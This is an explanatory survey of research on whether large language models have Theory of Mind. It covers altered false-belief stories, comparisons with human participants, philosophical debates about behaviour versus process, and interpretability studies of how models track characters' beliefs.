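If a model passes a false-belief story only because it has learned how such stories end, it should fail when someone changes the story so that the usual ending is wrong. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, tested this in February 2023, the same month that Kosinski released his preprint. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, he took two of Kosinski's stories and wrote four altered versions of each, each with a small change that should change the right answer.

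### A bag you can see through

In Kosinski's story, Sam cannot see inside a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When the story continued "She believes that the bag is full of", davinci-003 gave "chocolate", the correct answer, a probability of 99%. In Ullman's version, the bag is made of transparent plastic, "so you can see what is inside". Sam should now believe that it holds popcorn, but the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%.

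For each of Ullman's eight changes, the table gives the probability of the original answer, which the change makes wrong. The last four changes are to the story about John, Mark and the cat.

| What Ullman changed | What the character believes | What Sam loves eating, or where the character will look |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes it | 97% | 81% |
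| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

Davinci-003 preferred the wrong answer in 15 of the 16 cases. In the other, it correctly preferred the answer that Sam loves popcorn, by 58% to 36%. Ullman had originally reported this case as a failure too, but later found that he had apparently typed an extra space before "Sam finds the bag", which was enough to change the model's answer.

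Ullman concluded that the model had probably not acquired Theory of Mind, and that a few such failures should outweigh a high average score. Suppose a machine gets a hundred problems like 5 × 5 right and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Reporting that it multiplies with 99% accuracy would be misleading, because the failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers. But many people who know how to multiply would also get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads, so the failure shows that the machine lacks the method only if we can rule out other explanations.

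### GPT-4 and the familiar ending

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, applied Ullman's changes to the rest of Kosinski's stories wherever they fitted. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to hints from its owner. The table gives some scores on Sally-Anne stories for GPT-4, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time, and the older davinci-002. Each altered type had at most 20 stories.

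| Type of story | davinci-002 | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Kosinski's originals | – | 97.5% |
| Someone tells the character about the move | – | 83.3% |
| The question is about the person who moved the object | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| The object is on the containers, not in them | 71.4% | 0% |
| The containers are transparent | 66.7% | 0% |

A score of zero means GPT-4 was making a systematic error rather than guessing. It kept predicting that the character would look in the object's old location, even when the new one was in plain view. Three-year-olds make the opposite error, predicting that Sally will look where the marble really is.

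Davinci-002's higher scores don't show that it understood people better. Sap and colleagues had found that GPT-3 tended to name an object's latest location whatever the character had seen, and in the last three rows that location is the right answer.

Shapira and colleagues also describe an exchange with ChatGPT about Natalie, who puts a ring in a box and stays in the room while Michal moves it to another box. ChatGPT predicted that Natalie would look in the first box, since she "did not witness" the move. This is good evidence that the model was following a familiar pattern, because the story gave no reason to think she had missed anything. But GPT-4 usually answered correctly when someone told the character about the move, so it was not simply repeating the ending of the Sally-Anne story. It seems to have had more trouble when it had to infer what the character could see.

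Shapira and colleagues concluded that the models relied on shallow shortcuts. They suggested that because people seldom write down the obvious, a model trained on their writing may predict a surprising outcome. They also suggested that later training, which rewards models for being helpful, may lead them to treat every detail as important, including a label that the character cannot read.

They also argued that a model that fails even one Theory of Mind task "does not have ToM in general". This standard is too strict, because it implies that many adults, and any child who understands false belief but not sarcasm, have no Theory of Mind.

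### People make some of the same mistakes

Ullman had called his alterations trivial, but he had not tried them on people. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* gave one altered story each to 757 people online. It confirmed that GPT models did badly, but found that people also failed on half of the alterations. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) add in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that the models did significantly worse than the people.

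Nobody would conclude that the people who failed had no Theory of Mind. They may have recognised the familiar story and stopped reading carefully, or overlooked what a transparent box implies. Strachan and colleagues point out that the same two explanations could apply to the models, and that the experiment cannot distinguish between them. The remaining difference between people and models still needs an explanation.

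These stories were a side experiment in a study of 1,907 people and three main models. In the main part, about 50 people took each of five tests, and each model took every test 15 times in separate chats. The tests covered false belief, irony, hints (such as remarking on the heat to get someone to open a window), faux pas (saying something hurtful without realising it) and the Strange Stories. The table compares each model with people.

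| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Equal, near perfect | Equal, near perfect | Equal, near perfect |
| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hints | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Strange Stories | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Much worse | Better |

Strangely, the model that was weakest on the other tests beat people on the faux pas test, the only one where GPT-4 fell short. Strachan and colleagues investigated both results and found both misleading.

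### Lisa and the curtains

In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes in, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 answered that the remark would hurt Jill, but it usually replied to the key question that the story did not make clear whether Lisa knew. Of 349 such responses from the GPT models, two stated that the speaker knew.

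Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew. It might identify both possibilities without rating either as more likely. Or it might rate one as more likely but be too cautious to commit to it. To test these explanations, they asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know. GPT-4 answered every question correctly, so caution seemed to be the explanation.

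However, "she didn't know" was the right answer every time, so a model could get a perfect score by always giving that answer. The researchers wrote three versions of each of six new stories. The remark suggested that the speaker didn't know in one version, that she did know in another, and neither in the third. They gave these stories to the models and to 900 more people.

GPT-4's answers shifted with the evidence, as people's did. For the neutral stories, 42 of its 90 answers were unsure, compared with 28 of 303 from people. LLaMA2-70B's answers did not differ between stories where the remark implied knowledge and neutral ones. Its better-than-human score on the original test therefore probably reflected a tendency to answer that characters don't know things.

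On the original scores alone, LLaMA2-70B looked better than GPT-4 at understanding a faux pas. The follow-ups reversed that conclusion by varying the question and the right answer separately. Strachan and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's caution comes from training meant to stop it making things up. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

### The defence once made of three-year-olds

Bloom and German had argued that a child can fail the false-belief task because of its other demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, made the same argument about models and tested the general principle by measuring the same knowledge in an easier and a harder way. For example, an experimenter can measure the probability a model assigns to the last word of a passage, or can ask the model which word is likely to come next. Asking also requires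 the model to understand the question.

The researchers tested 13 openly available models with between one billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Models generally did worse when asked in the harder way, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. This effect of size on the gap was statistically significant in three of the four areas tested. The researchers also followed one model through its training, and it showed abilities earlier when asked in the easier way. Psychologists see a similar pattern in children, where a confusing question hurts younger children's performance more than older children's.

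None of these experiments involved Theory of Mind, so they show only that a model can answer wrongly on one test and still have knowledge that another test would reveal. They also suggest that this defence should become less convincing as models get larger, at least for demands such as understanding the question.

Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman himself, apply the argument to altered stories. As models improve, researchers have to write trickier stories to catch them out, and these demand more reasoning about things other than minds, so a model can be "wrong for the wrong reasons". Also, a child watching a puppet show chooses what to look at, whereas readers of a story assume that the writer mentions things because they matter. If a story states that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in a transparent bag, a sensible reader may wonder whether she has to rely on the label after all.

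These are good reasons to be careful, but they do not show which demand makes a model fail. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tried to find out by spelling out one step of the reasoning at a time. They used 14 stories about transparent containers with misleading labels and collected 20 answers to each from GPT-4.

| What the story adds | GPT-4 correct (June 2023 version) |
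|---|---|
| Nothing beyond "transparent" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| She looks at the container after reading the label | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

GPT-4 did much better when the story stated that the character recognised the contents. Adding that anyone could see inside made no difference, so the word "transparent" was apparently not the difficulty. The added length does not explain the improvement either, since a sentence of the same length about the label helped much less. GPT-3.5 also improved, but only to 54%, barely better than guessing.

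*Understanding Large Language Models* takes this as evidence that the models had a poor understanding of the physical world, rather than of beliefs, because they had never seen a transparent bag. That explanation does not fit the second row of the table well. The story stated that the contents were visible, but GPT-4 failed to conclude that someone who looked would know what they were.

Pi and colleagues accept that connecting what a person sees with what she knows is arguably a crucial part of Theory of Mind. In Wellman and Liu's research, children usually understood, before they passed a false-belief task, that someone who has not seen a thing may not know about it. The defence that three-year-olds fail because of limits in memory and self-control, which are separate from Theory of Mind, therefore applies only partly to GPT-4. When the story stated what a character knew, GPT-4 could use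 that to predict her behaviour, which is more than pattern matching, but it often could not work out what she knew by itself.

### Why a later pass is also ambiguous

Ullman did not publish a program for generating more altered stories, because developers could use its output as training data. A model might then learn to handle the possible stories without learning to reason about beliefs. In a footnote, he apologised to future researchers for probably having contributed to this problem already.

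Hu and colleagues call this problem "training away". They compare it to a machine that answers multiplication problems by looking them up in a table. Whenever someone finds a mistake, the owner adds the right answer to the table. The machine's score rises and its mistakes become harder to find, but it still cannot multiply. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether the developer of a commercial model has done something similar, so Hu and colleagues recommend testing openly available models, which stay the same after release.

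The problem affects standard tests too. Critics of the study by Strachan and colleagues argue that GPT-4 was probably trained on the published tests. The researchers also wrote new items for every published test, and GPT-4 did about as well on those, which weakens the criticism. But the new items followed the same logic as the old ones, so GPT-4 could still have relied on a familiar pattern.

Shapira and colleagues looked for contamination more directly by testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on both the public questions from a test of social reasoning and a second set that its creators had kept secret. Neither model did significantly worse on the secret questions. This is some evidence that the models had not memorised the public ones, but the researchers called the result inconclusive because the models might still have trained on similar examples.

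A model corrected on the popcorn story may still have learned something general about what people can see. To find out, researchers need new stories in which the same principle applies but the wording and objects are unfamiliar.

### Which failures persist

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote such stories to test more recent models. Most were reasoning models, which developers train to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. In one story, Jake finds a see-through box of toys labelled "nike shoes". In another, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is away.

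The table gives the average score on the questions about each story, where 1 means a correct answer with a correct explanation. The researchers report no scores for the eighth alteration, which asks about the person who moved the object.

| Alteration | Claude | Claude, reasoning off | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The box with the false label is see-through | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
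| The character cannot read | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| A friend has told him the truth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| He wrote the false label himself | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| The other person phones about the move | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The object moves between transparent containers | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The object is on things, not in them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In these models, most of the failures from 2023 had therefore largely disappeared. Two persisted, both in stories where the character should notice the object when he comes back into the room. GPT-4 had scored zero on the same two alterations in 2023. Developers have released stronger models since this study, so its scores do not show how the best models of late 2026 would do.

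The story's wording may partly explain the zeros in the last row. In Ullman's version, John looks around the room when he returns. De Haan and colleagues left that sentence out but kept the one that says the character doesn't know what happened while he was away. A person asked where Adu will look for the flower might reasonably name the chest, thinking of where he will go before he notices anything. The researchers did not give the stories to people, which is a serious omission given what Strachan and colleagues had found.

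However, Claude's summary of its reasoning suggests a less subtle error. Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would go to the chest, without considering that the flower was in plain view. Ullman designed his method to expose this mistake.

De Haan and colleagues think the two stories are hard because the reader has to picture the scene, which people do without effort. Their other results fit this explanation fairly well. The models mostly did well on the story about Jake's see-through box, which states outright that you can see what is inside. In the two harder stories, the reader has to work out what Adu can see.

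They also argue that reasoning helps models use an existing ability more reliably. With its reasoning turned off, Claude first answered that Jake would believe a false label he had written himself, because the label would "override his memory". When the researchers asked why, it corrected its answer. The example is suggestive, but each alteration had only one story, so the difference between the two versions of Claude rests on very few answers.

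The benefit of reasoning looks less straightforward in results that Kim and others published in 2025 and that de Haan and colleagues reproduce. The results are for a reworded version of the ToMi stories and include OpenAI's o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Correct on false belief | Correct on true belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not a reasoning model | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
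| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini became almost perfect on false belief and much worse on true belief, while its average stayed at about 64%. It seems to have become more likely to answer as if someone in the story was mistaken. Another OpenAI model, o1, did not show this trade-off as its reasoning effort increased, but even at the highest setting it scored 97% on false belief and only 49% on true belief. Both models would have looked near perfect on a benchmark containing only false-belief stories.

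Many four- and five-year-olds also pass false-belief stories but fail true-belief ones, possibly because they are looking for a catch in an easy question. The same explanation could apply to a model trained on thousands of descriptions of the Sally-Anne task, which nearly always has a catch.

Failures on these stories also do not predict how a model will do when it has to anticipate an opponent. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 played a disguised form of rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned about its moves to different depths. GPT-5 adapted to the more sophisticated opponents and outperformed people, although it had scored zero on the story about the flower on the suitcase.

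## 2024 to 2026: the same answers or the same process

A researcher who watched GPT-5 play games and one who gave it altered stories could disagree about whether it has Theory of Mind. Hu and colleagues argue that they may also mean different things by "having" Theory of Mind. One may want a model to give the same answers as people, while the other wants it to reach them the way people do.

### From passing a task to having an ability

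According to Hu and colleagues, researchers equate passing the Sally-Anne task with being able to attribute a false belief, and then equate that ability with having Theory of Mind. Either step can be wrong. The child who learned the word "basket" from his brother passes without attributing anything to Sally. Bloom and German had already objected to the second step, arguing that there is more to understanding minds than understanding false belief.

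To show what can go wrong, Hu and colleagues imagine an engineer who hears about the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and watches whether it touches its own forehead when it sees its reflection. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, and the robot passes. The engineer concludes that either the robot recognises itself or the test is invalid for people too.

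As with Kosinski's dilemma, neither conclusion follows, because the robot and the child can pass the test in different ways. The robot's case is unusually clear because anyone can read its program. Nobody wrote such a rule into a language model, so a critic who suspects that the model uses one has to find it.

Hu and colleagues define two standards for comparing a model with a person when both infer a mental state from the same action. Behaviour matching requires only that the model infer the same mental state as the person. Computation matching requires the model to use the same kind of procedure as the person. A still stricter standard also requires that procedure to use a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions.

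A machine that multiplies by looking up products in a table can match people's behaviour without matching their computation. Hu and colleagues concede that people sometimes use a table too, as most of us do for 7 × 8. So even in arithmetic, people may use more than one process.

They use the distinction to explain why the findings on language models conflict. Most positive findings, such as Kosinski's, rest on models matching people's scores. Most negative ones, such as Ullman's, come from altered stories and are offered as evidence that models get their answers differently than people do. Both kinds of finding can be true if a model matches people on the standard stories by a process that fails on others.

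This explains part of the disagreement, but the altered stories are tests of behaviour too. People did better on them than the models, so those models had not matched people's behaviour. If a model got every alteration right, Ullman's method would provide no evidence that its process differed from people's. Much of the dispute is therefore about how wide a range of behaviour a model has to match, and the best-known behavioural standards require a very wide range.

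### Being predictable as a believer

Dennett, who had suggested the puppet-show test in 1978, defended a behavioural account of belief. In "True Believers" he describes a strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. On his view, anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively this way really has beliefs, and nothing further has to be true of its internal workings.

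Dennett held that beliefs are more than a convenient fiction. He imagined a Martian who could trace every physical event on Earth but had no concept of belief or desire. The Martian would find it miraculous when an Earthling correctly predicted someone's behaviour from that person's beliefs. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes his explanation that human affairs contain patterns that "impose themselves, not quite inexorably but with great vigor". The Martian would miss these patterns even though its physics was correct.

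To apply the standard to Theory of Mind, we would ask whether we predict a system's behaviour best by supposing that it has beliefs about other people's beliefs. *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, suggests that the predictions might also have to hold in situations nobody has yet observed. It adds that a description that keeps working in new situations will probably have to reflect what causes the behaviour. If so, meeting a demanding behavioural standard would also be indirect evidence about the process.

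Alan Turing's test of 1950 is similarly open-ended. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in other rooms and tries to tell which is which. She can ask anything, so she can tell the Sally-Anne story, make the basket transparent, and ask the machine why it thinks she made that change. In a text used by the online course *24.09x Minds and Machines*, the philosopher Ned Block calls the test an "especially influential behaviorist definition of intelligence". Turing may not have meant it as a definition. He said in a 1952 discussion that his question was not the same as whether machines think, but was near enough for his purposes.

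Dispositional accounts of belief, which go back to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, also identify a belief with a pattern of behaviour. Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket consists in being ready to look there, to tell Anne so if asked, and to be surprised if she finds the basket empty. She might do none of these things, perhaps because she has lost interest in the marble, and still have the belief. Similarly, having Theory of Mind would consist in being ready to respond to other people's beliefs in indefinitely many situations, most of which will never arise.

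A test only samples such a pattern, so it can be wrong about someone, which was impossible under Bridgman's original formula. The child who memorised "basket" fails the broad standard once someone asks him about another story. GPT-4 failed it in 2023 because it got every story with transparent containers wrong, regardless of the process that produced its answers.

The pattern could also include what someone does unprompted. Hu and colleagues point out that people who watch simple animations of shapes can hardly help attributing goals and even emotions to them, whereas models often need a prompt before they reason about minds. A question-and-answer test cannot measure this difference, because the question is a prompt.

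### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that even the broadest behavioural standard is not enough to establish intelligence. He imagined programmers listing every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Their machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly like the one it is having and types the next line. It would do as well as a person in any conversation a judge might choose, including those that never happen, so it matches a person in its dispositions as well as its actual behaviour. Yet it only looks up its replies, and Block thought the machine obviously had no intelligence of its own. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

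Nobody could build this machine. If the judge chose from only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 50 turns, the table would need replies to 1,000⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰, different sequences, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block's argument doesn't require the machine to be buildable, because an imaginary case is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is. But the table's size matters when weighing evidence about real systems, because a one-entry table could pass the Sally-Anne task, but no feasible table could cover an hour of open conversation.

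*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that his machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. The behaviour might fall short because, for example, the programmers finished the machine's list of responses in advance, so it can't discuss an object the judge has just put in front of it. A defender of Block could add a camera and extend the list to cover every possible picture, which would make it even longer.

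Block seems right that the same answers do not logically guarantee the same kind of mind. But we can rule out a lookup table for a real machine that handles a wide range of new situations. The machine might still use something more compact than a table and less general than what people use. Researchers can look for this directly in a language model because they can inspect and change every number inside it.

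### Finding a belief inside a model

A language model passes each word of a text through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones. The model's internal state at any point is a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to read some fact off the activations. They can also copy activations from one story into another (patching) or push them in a chosen direction (steering). A successful probe shows only that the information is there, while patching and steering can show whether it affects the answer.

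*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early example in which Zhu and others (2024) gave false-belief stories to two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Probes of the models' internal activations could identify what the character believed separately from what was true. Changing these activations changed the models' answers, even on tasks the probes had not been trained on. Bortoletto and others then found that a model's representation of the facts stays fairly stable when the wording of a prompt changes, while its representation of a character's belief shifts even with changes that should not matter. This resembles the fragility that Ullman found in models' answers.

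Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out the steps models take to answer such questions. They studied Llama-3-70B in most detail, but also a larger Llama model and Qwen2.5-14B. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model labels each person, container and drink by order of appearance, and stores the labels for Bob and his bottle alongside "beer". When the question mentions Carla and her cup, the model uses their labels to find the label of the matching drink. It then uses that label to look back at the story and fetch the word "coffee".

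Evidence for the labels comes from a second story, in which Carla comes first and her drink is tea. The researchers copied the model's state at the end of that story's question into the original story. When they copied from the late layers, the answer became "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied from somewhat earlier layers, it became "beer", which was wrong for both questions. At that stage the state contained something like "the first drink", which in the original story was Bob's beer.

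If the story states that one character can see the other, the model uses another step of the same kind to add the second character's actions to what the first character knows. This is a systematic method rather than a memorised ending. But Bob and Carla handle different containers, so in the basic stories a character may not know what a container holds but never has a false belief about it.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied contexts in which belief and reality conflict, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Models with about seven billion parameters could report both colours. The researchers searched the models' activations for small components that controlled the answer and found two kinds.

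They call the first component a value slot because it holds a colour. Patching it changes the answer to the colour from the other story, whether the question is about Anna's belief or the cup's actual colour. A slot identified from questions about belief had 87–95% as much control over answers about reality as over answers about belief, so it does not mark the colour as something Anna merely believes.

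The other kind, which they call routers, acts where the question is asked and determines whether the answer comes from Anna's belief or from reality. When the researchers patched in a router from a context about a different object in a third colour, the answer switched between Anna's colour and the real one every time, and the third colour never appeared. Belief and reality have separate routers. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing a random component of the same size made almost no difference.

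Steele and colleagues also tested beliefs that the model had to infer. Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. When the researchers swapped which painter Carol saw, the model's answer changed in about 99% of cases. The inferred belief ended up in much the same slot as a stated one. Models with about three billion parameters could not do this task reliably and often named the last colour mentioned.

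In one of their checks, a probe identified with perfect accuracy whether a colour word came from the clause about belief or the clause about reality, yet the slot that controlled the answer did not use this information. A probe can therefore find information that a model does not use to answer. The researchers limit their claim to reports of what someone thinks, because they did not ask the models to predict what anyone would do.

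### Beliefs, photographs and Python

None of this shows whether the mechanism is specific to beliefs. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Steele, Wen and Han report that the same slot-and-router mechanism handles fictional, counterfactual and past situations. Sahin, Webb and Frankland studied the question with stories closer to the Sally-Anne task in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026). They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B and repeated some analyses with Gemma-2-27B.

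In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off, and then the owner moves the truck to Juniper Lane. A matching story replaces Alice with a photograph taken before the move, as in the task Zaitchik gave to children. A third version is a few lines of Python code. After `b = a.copy()`, `b` keeps its old contents when `a` changes, but after `b = a`, `b` changes too. In each version, something either goes out of date or stays current when the situation changes.

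For each of Qwen2.5-14B's 1,920 attention heads, the researchers copied the head's output from one prompt into another and measured how far the answer moved. Some pairs of prompts differed in whether the belief was out of date, and others in what the right answer was. Heads in layers 29–35 mattered most for the first difference, and heads in layers 36–46 for the second. When the prompts differed in both ways, the sum of each head's two separate effects had a correlation of 0.98 with its measured effect.

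The scores for being out of date were also similar across the three kinds of material. They correlated at 0.87 between beliefs and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs. If the model used a mechanism specific to reasoning about people, we would expect its pattern for Alice's belief to look less like its pattern for a Python variable.

Despite the correlations, the same heads could still be running different processes. The researchers therefore measured how the activity of 22 heads changed when a belief, a photograph or a variable went out of date, then added each change to the heads' activity on prompts of all three kinds. The table shows each change's effect on the answer as a percentage of the effect of the change taken from the same kind of material as the prompt.

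| Change taken from | Effect on belief stories | Effect on photograph stories | Effect on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

Steering with a change measured on photographs moved answers about beliefs slightly more than steering with a change measured on beliefs. The transfer was much weaker in some other directions, so the three processes are related but not identical. Steering also shifted the later heads' attention between the truck's old and new locations, which suggests that the earlier heads direct the later heads' attention.

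Sahin and colleagues take their results as evidence against the models relying on a memorised story, since a Python program contains nothing resembling Sally. They acknowledge that they used three simple story templates, and that failing to find machinery specific to beliefs does not show that the model has none. They also say they have not established whether the models also "perform mentalizing".

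The photograph of the truck and the copied variable are out of date rather than mistaken, and Alice's belief is out of date too. If the heads only kept track of old copies, they would still get these stories right, and the mechanism would be close to the "last saw it" rule. But people also acquire false beliefs from lies and misleading labels. The researchers have not tested a character who sees an object move and is then wrongly told that it has moved back, which would be a good way to find out how much the mechanism covers.

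Other evidence, which is compatible with these findings, suggests that some parts of models matter especially for beliefs. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for investigating how models work, identifies heads that support answers about what other people believe. Disabling them harmed such answers more at later stages of a model's training. This shows that the heads matter for beliefs, but they may also matter for photographs. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports "suggestive evidence" that models use some of the same machinery for Theory of Mind and for working out what a speaker means, as many psychologists think people do.

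### What models learn from the word "thinks"

Researchers can also study the process by asking what a model could have learned from text. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 192 short passages in which someone moves an object while its owner is either present or away. Each passage ends with an unfinished sentence, either "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the old and new locations.

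Fourteen of the 41 models (34%) responded reliably to whether John had seen the move. The average model was right 56.4% of the time and the best 74.5%, while 613 people, who each read one passage, were right 82.7% of the time. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in a model's size.

The researchers then tested whether word patterns could explain people's answers. For all 41 models, they predicted those answers more accurately when they also took into account whether John had seen the move. People's sensitivity to what John knows may therefore depend on something besides the statistics of language. But the sample left out the strongest commercial models, and the 41 fairly small models tested may have extracted much less information from text than it contains.

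Both models and people were also more likely to choose the old location when the last sentence used "John thinks" rather than "John looks". We usually say that someone "thinks" something when we doubt it and "knows" it when we don't, so "thinks" hints that John is mistaken. The effect was about as large in people as in the average model, which suggests that language statistics could account for this bias.

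In some models, the hint affects the answers so strongly that the story has little effect. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same passages to 17 models, including four sizes of OLMo 2. OLMo 2's training data is public, so the researchers could check that the passages were not in it. The table shows how often each size of OLMo 2 answered correctly after its main training on text.

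| Situation and wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| False belief, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |

After "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model chose the old location in 94% of the false-belief passages and 81% of the true-belief ones. Its high score on false belief is therefore weak evidence that it kept track of what the character had seen. With the other wording, the largest model did fairly well on both kinds of passage. Training for reasoning strengthened the influence of "thinks" across the models tested, and training to follow instructions weakened it somewhat.

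Kouwenhoven and colleagues used steering to confirm that the word had this effect. They measured how the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model differed between the two wordings, then added that difference to its activations on passages without "thinks". The model became more accurate on false beliefs and less accurate on true ones. The hint in "thinks" may affect models much as an easy question affects the four- and five-year-olds who suspect a trick.

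Because OLMo 2's developers also publish versions saved during training, researchers can see when an ability appears. The model reached 80% on a grammar test after seeing 0.05% of its training text, but did better than chance on false belief only after 12.5%. (Kouwenhoven and colleagues describe this as 25 times longer, though their percentages imply 250.)

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, a family of models trained on about a tenth as much text. The Pythia models stayed at chance whatever their size, and so did the smallest OLMo 2. Only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 improved, and only late in training. To do better than chance, a model apparently needs to be large and to train on far more text than any person reads or hears in a lifetime.

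The larger OLMo 2 models also learned to report where the object was before they learned to report where someone would look for it. We would expect this order if the second ability builds on the first, but other results fit that idea badly. Rivière and colleagues tested the 13-billion model on the character who moves the object, and so knows where it is. After "thinks", the model gave the old location for that character too. It also often correctly predicted where the person who first placed the object would look for it, but was poor at naming that person. Someone who had worked out John's belief from the events of the story would know that John had put the book in the box.

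### No agreed human process to match

To apply computation matching, we would need to know how people infer what others think and want. Hu and colleagues list three kinds of account. In the first, people have a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and work backwards from an action to its likely cause. In the second, they imagine themselves in the other person's position and see what they would decide. In the third, they go straight from visible features, such as how something moves, to a judgement about its mind.

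Psychologists have stated the first account most precisely, using Bayes' rule:

P(belief given action) ∝ P(action given belief) × P(belief)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose Sally is equally likely to think the marble is in the basket or the box, and goes where she thinks it is 95% of the time. If we see her go to the basket, the probability that she thinks the marble is there is 95%. The usual Sally-Anne question requires the opposite inference, from what Sally has seen to what she will do, so a correct answer would not show that the test-taker can do this calculation.

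Hu and colleagues recommend tests built around such an account. In one called AGENT, a model learns from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. It then has to predict that the character will go through a hole in a barrier instead of walking around the barrier. This is a better test than another story about a marble, because the scene changes while the principle stays the same. But it is still a test of behaviour, and a model might pass it without using Bayes' rule.

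As Hu and colleagues point out, researchers who look inside a model still have to decide which internal features count as part of Theory of Mind, and that depends on what they think Theory of Mind is. Someone who expects a special mechanism for minds can take the shared heads that Sahin and colleagues found as evidence that Qwen lacks Theory of Mind. But Perner held that children come to understand belief when they come to understand representations in general, including photographs. On his view, machinery that treats beliefs and photographs alike is roughly what a model ought to have.

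The evidence about people is mixed. Sahin and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which the right temporoparietal junction responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, maps or signs, although other researchers have questioned what this comparison shows. In another study, activity there reflected what someone believed but not whether the belief was true. The heads in Qwen seem to do the opposite, since they respond to whether something is out of date and carry little information about its content. Some older autistic children pass the photograph task but fail the false-belief task, which also suggests that people handle the two differently.

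On the other hand, children's false-belief scores correlate with their scores on a card-sorting game that has no people in it. People may well use general-purpose processes for much of the false-belief task and something more specialised for the rest. A brain region that responds more to beliefs does not necessarily do the whole task, just as the attention heads that respond to photographs are not necessarily all that Qwen uses.

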